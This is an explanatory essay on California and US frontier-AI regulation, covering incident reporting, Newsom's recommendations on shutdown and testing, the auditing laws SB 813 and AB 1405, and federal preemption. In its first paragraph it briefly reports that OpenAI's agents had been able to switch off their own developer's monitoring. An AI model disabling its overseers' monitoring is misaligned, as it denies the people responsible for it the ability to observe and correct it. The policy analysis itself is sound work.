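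OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass" another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. Because of the word "could", nobody would have to prove an injury or a billion dollars of damage, and the attack on Hugging Face would very probably have qualified. But the definition would not cover a model that knocked a hospital's computers offline without exposing any records, or agents that only switched off their own developer's monitoring, as OpenAI's agents had been able to do.

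The request also suited OpenAI, which had already disclosed its incident voluntarily, because a legal duty would apply to competitors that might prefer to keep quiet. Calvin, who had followed the company's dealings with Wiener's bill, found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", since that support came only after Newsom had signed. But he welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers. The proposal would have improved the law, even though it served OpenAI's interests.

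OpenAI made its request when the legislative session was almost over. In September, Newsom was still asking his agencies how to expand the list of reportable incidents.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Newsom made that request in an executive order on 18 September. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that he wanted recommendations by 16 November on four changes to state law: outside evaluation of models, independent verification of developers' frameworks, a kill switch, and reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The bill he vetoed had included some of these. The order only required state agencies to write recommendations, so it did not impose any of the changes on developers.

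The state released the results on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who designs regulatory systems for AI. The table compares the recommendations with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed.

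| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard of safety | A court, by asking what was reasonable | The developer, in its framework | The state, in baseline standards for all AI companies |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | None required, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
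| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its model down | No duty | Verified shutdown protocols, and power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Events that increase the risk of a critical harm | Four kinds of event, three of which require harm | A longer list |
| Recursive self-improvement | No special rule | No special rule | Power for the state to cap it |

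The recommendations are stricter than SB 53 in every row and stricter than SB 1047 in some. Newsom complained in 2024 that SB 1047 ignored how people use AI and covered only the largest models. Baseline standards for all AI companies would address the second complaint, but testing during training would not address the first, because it has nothing to do with how people use the finished model.

The baseline standards would change the law of fault most. Calder, which promised only to "consider" outside testing, could no longer set itself an easy rule. If the state required 28 days of outside testing and Calder did none, the attorney general would presumably have to prove only that Calder had skipped the testing, not that it had been careless. Calder would also know in advance exactly what it had to do, which it would not under a reasonable care standard.

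But a baseline covers only the dangers the state anticipated. If the state required tests for chemical and biological weapons but overlooked water systems, Marlow could skip the water test without breaking any rule. Traffic law addresses this problem with both speed limits and a duty to drive carefully, so a driver who does 30 miles an hour through thick fog can be at fault even where the limit is 40. California could likewise set baseline standards for known AI dangers and impose a duty of care for the rest. That would be stronger than either approach alone, but it would revive the complaint that developers cannot know in advance what the duty of care requires.

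The shutdown power would not have to depend on fault. If a model were attacking power stations, the state would want to stop it whether its developer had been reckless or unlucky. SB 1047's ban on release likewise concerned the danger of the model, not the conduct of the company. Deciding what counts as an emergency is difficult. An attack in progress clearly qualifies, but a worrying test result might not, and a mistaken order could cut off millions of customers.

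The cap on recursive self-improvement has a similar problem with definitions. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asked whether it would count as recursive self-improvement if a developer used a coding agent to improve its training software, or let an agent run experiments and choose the best results. Lorica is openly sceptical of new regulation, but the question is fair, since developers already use AI for such work. The ambiguity matters even more if the cap applies regardless of fault, because a developer that misread a vague term might then only reduce its penalty by showing that its reading was sensible, whereas under a duty of reasonable care it could argue that it had met the duty.

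None of the recommendations in the governor's announcement sets a penalty, creates a right to sue or changes civil liability. If SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million also applied to the new standards, the largest developers could afford to ignore them, and the shutdown power would be the more serious threat.

Legislation will depend on Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. He has pledged to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

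### Outside verification under SB 813 and AB 1405

California has already begun to create the auditors these recommendations would need. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 provides for *independent verification organisations*, which assess how safe AI systems are. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out covered audits from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

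Neither law generally requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. The Assembly committee's staff, analysing SB 813 in July, found that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, despite several attempts. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who was qualified to audit AI, what standards auditors should apply, and how to keep them independent and accountable. They inferred this from a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three other industry groups called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The two laws are meant to supply the missing framework.

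An early version of SB 813, from April 2025, would have given developers immunity from civil suits for harm caused by an AI model if a private body chosen by the attorney general had certified the model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A summary by LegiPlex describes a milder version, in which certification created a legal presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

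Suppose a certifier approves Marlow's model after a hurried inspection, and an attacker then uses the model to kill 120 people. With immunity, the victims' families would lose a negligence suit even if they proved Marlow was careless. With an ordinary rebuttable presumption, they could still win if they produced enough evidence to overcome it. Either version of SB 813 would have protected developers against claims that they breached the duty of care they already owe under general law.

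The shield was gone by July 2026. The committee's text provided that, in a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 1047 had treated the quality of a developer's protocol in almost the same words. Marlow could show the jury its audit, and the families could present evidence that the auditor spent one afternoon on it. The text also provided that the law did not create liability solely because a company had failed to meet a state standard.

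The signed law does not appear to restore the early protection from lawsuits. McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency and lists rules on verifiers' expertise, methods and independence, but mentions no such protection. The law takes effect on 1 January.

The July text also contained something close to a standard of care for developers who volunteered for assessment. It had two tiers, one for complying with existing law and an advanced one for going well beyond it. An assessment under the advanced tier had to consider whether the system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse, and the severity and likelihood of harm. A judge deciding whether a risk was unreasonable under SB 1047 would have weighed much the same things. But a developer could decline the assessment, so the most careless companies would be the least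 likely to ask for one.

Industry groups disliked even the voluntary version. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member commission proposed in July could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, complained that Ohio and Connecticut were working on different schemes. But OpenAI supported both laws.

### What a compulsory audit checks

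Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, largely copies SB 53 but goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires this. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any material departures from it and the reasons for them, and how well the company's internal controls work. The state can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

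The audit makes promises easier to enforce but doesn't make them stronger. An auditor at Northfield would probably discover that the company had released its model nine days early. Calder would pass its audit because it had promised to consider outside testing and had considered it.

The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, would also deal with Calder. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to have a federally licensed verification organisation assess twice a year whether their framework and precautions were adequate, as well as whether they had followed the framework. A new federal centre could refer problems to the attorney general. The verifier would exercise some of the judgement that SB 1047 left to a court, and could do so before anyone was hurt. Developers would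 owe something close to a duty of care if the law treated a finding of inadequacy as a violation, but they could ignore the finding if it were only advice.

### What federal preemption would change

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call *preemption*. In 2025 it considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending package, Government Technology reported. That attempt had failed by July 2025. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed the new state bills and found they had moved towards transparency and away from liability.

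The administration then tried other methods, including Executive Order 14365 and the White House's National Policy Framework for AI. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) warned in August that state laws might face challenges under either one. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. To override one, the government would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Newsom proposed to strengthen it.

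The White House has preferred voluntary promises. In October it and several leading AI companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described the commitment as a path towards self-regulation and considered it largely a positive step, but thought it left questions open. It creates no statutory duty of care or disclosure, though a company that publicly promised a precaution and then skipped it could still face a claim under a state law against misleading business practices.

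Congress may take up the subject again in 2027. Democrats take the majority in January, and the technology coalition Chamber of Progress has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). OpenAI wants a national law with mandatory standards and a mechanism for pausing development. Its strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism", is for states to pass compatible laws that eventually become the national standard. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states can exceed. Wiener opposes broad preemption.

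If Congress simply banned states from regulating frontier models, developers would lose their clearest duties, which are those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act to publish a framework and follow it. Negligence law, which imposes their vaguest duty, would probably remain, but a victim trying to prove carelessness would have fewer published documents to rely on.

A federal disclosure law could instead set a maximum. Large developers everywhere would have to publish plans and follow them, but California could not add its baseline standards, and no state could pass a law like SB 1047. If the federal law set a minimum, states could still do both. OpenAI and other developers would like a single national rule so that they don't have to meet several different ones. But a mistake in the federal standard would then apply everywhere, with no stricter state to show what another approach could achieve.

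The effect on older laws would also depend on the preemption clause's wording. A clause limited to statutes that specifically regulate AI development would not affect Bonta's suit against OpenAI, because unfair competition and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business. But a clause covering any state law "as applied to" frontier models could end that suit, and perhaps negligence claims by people injured by a model.
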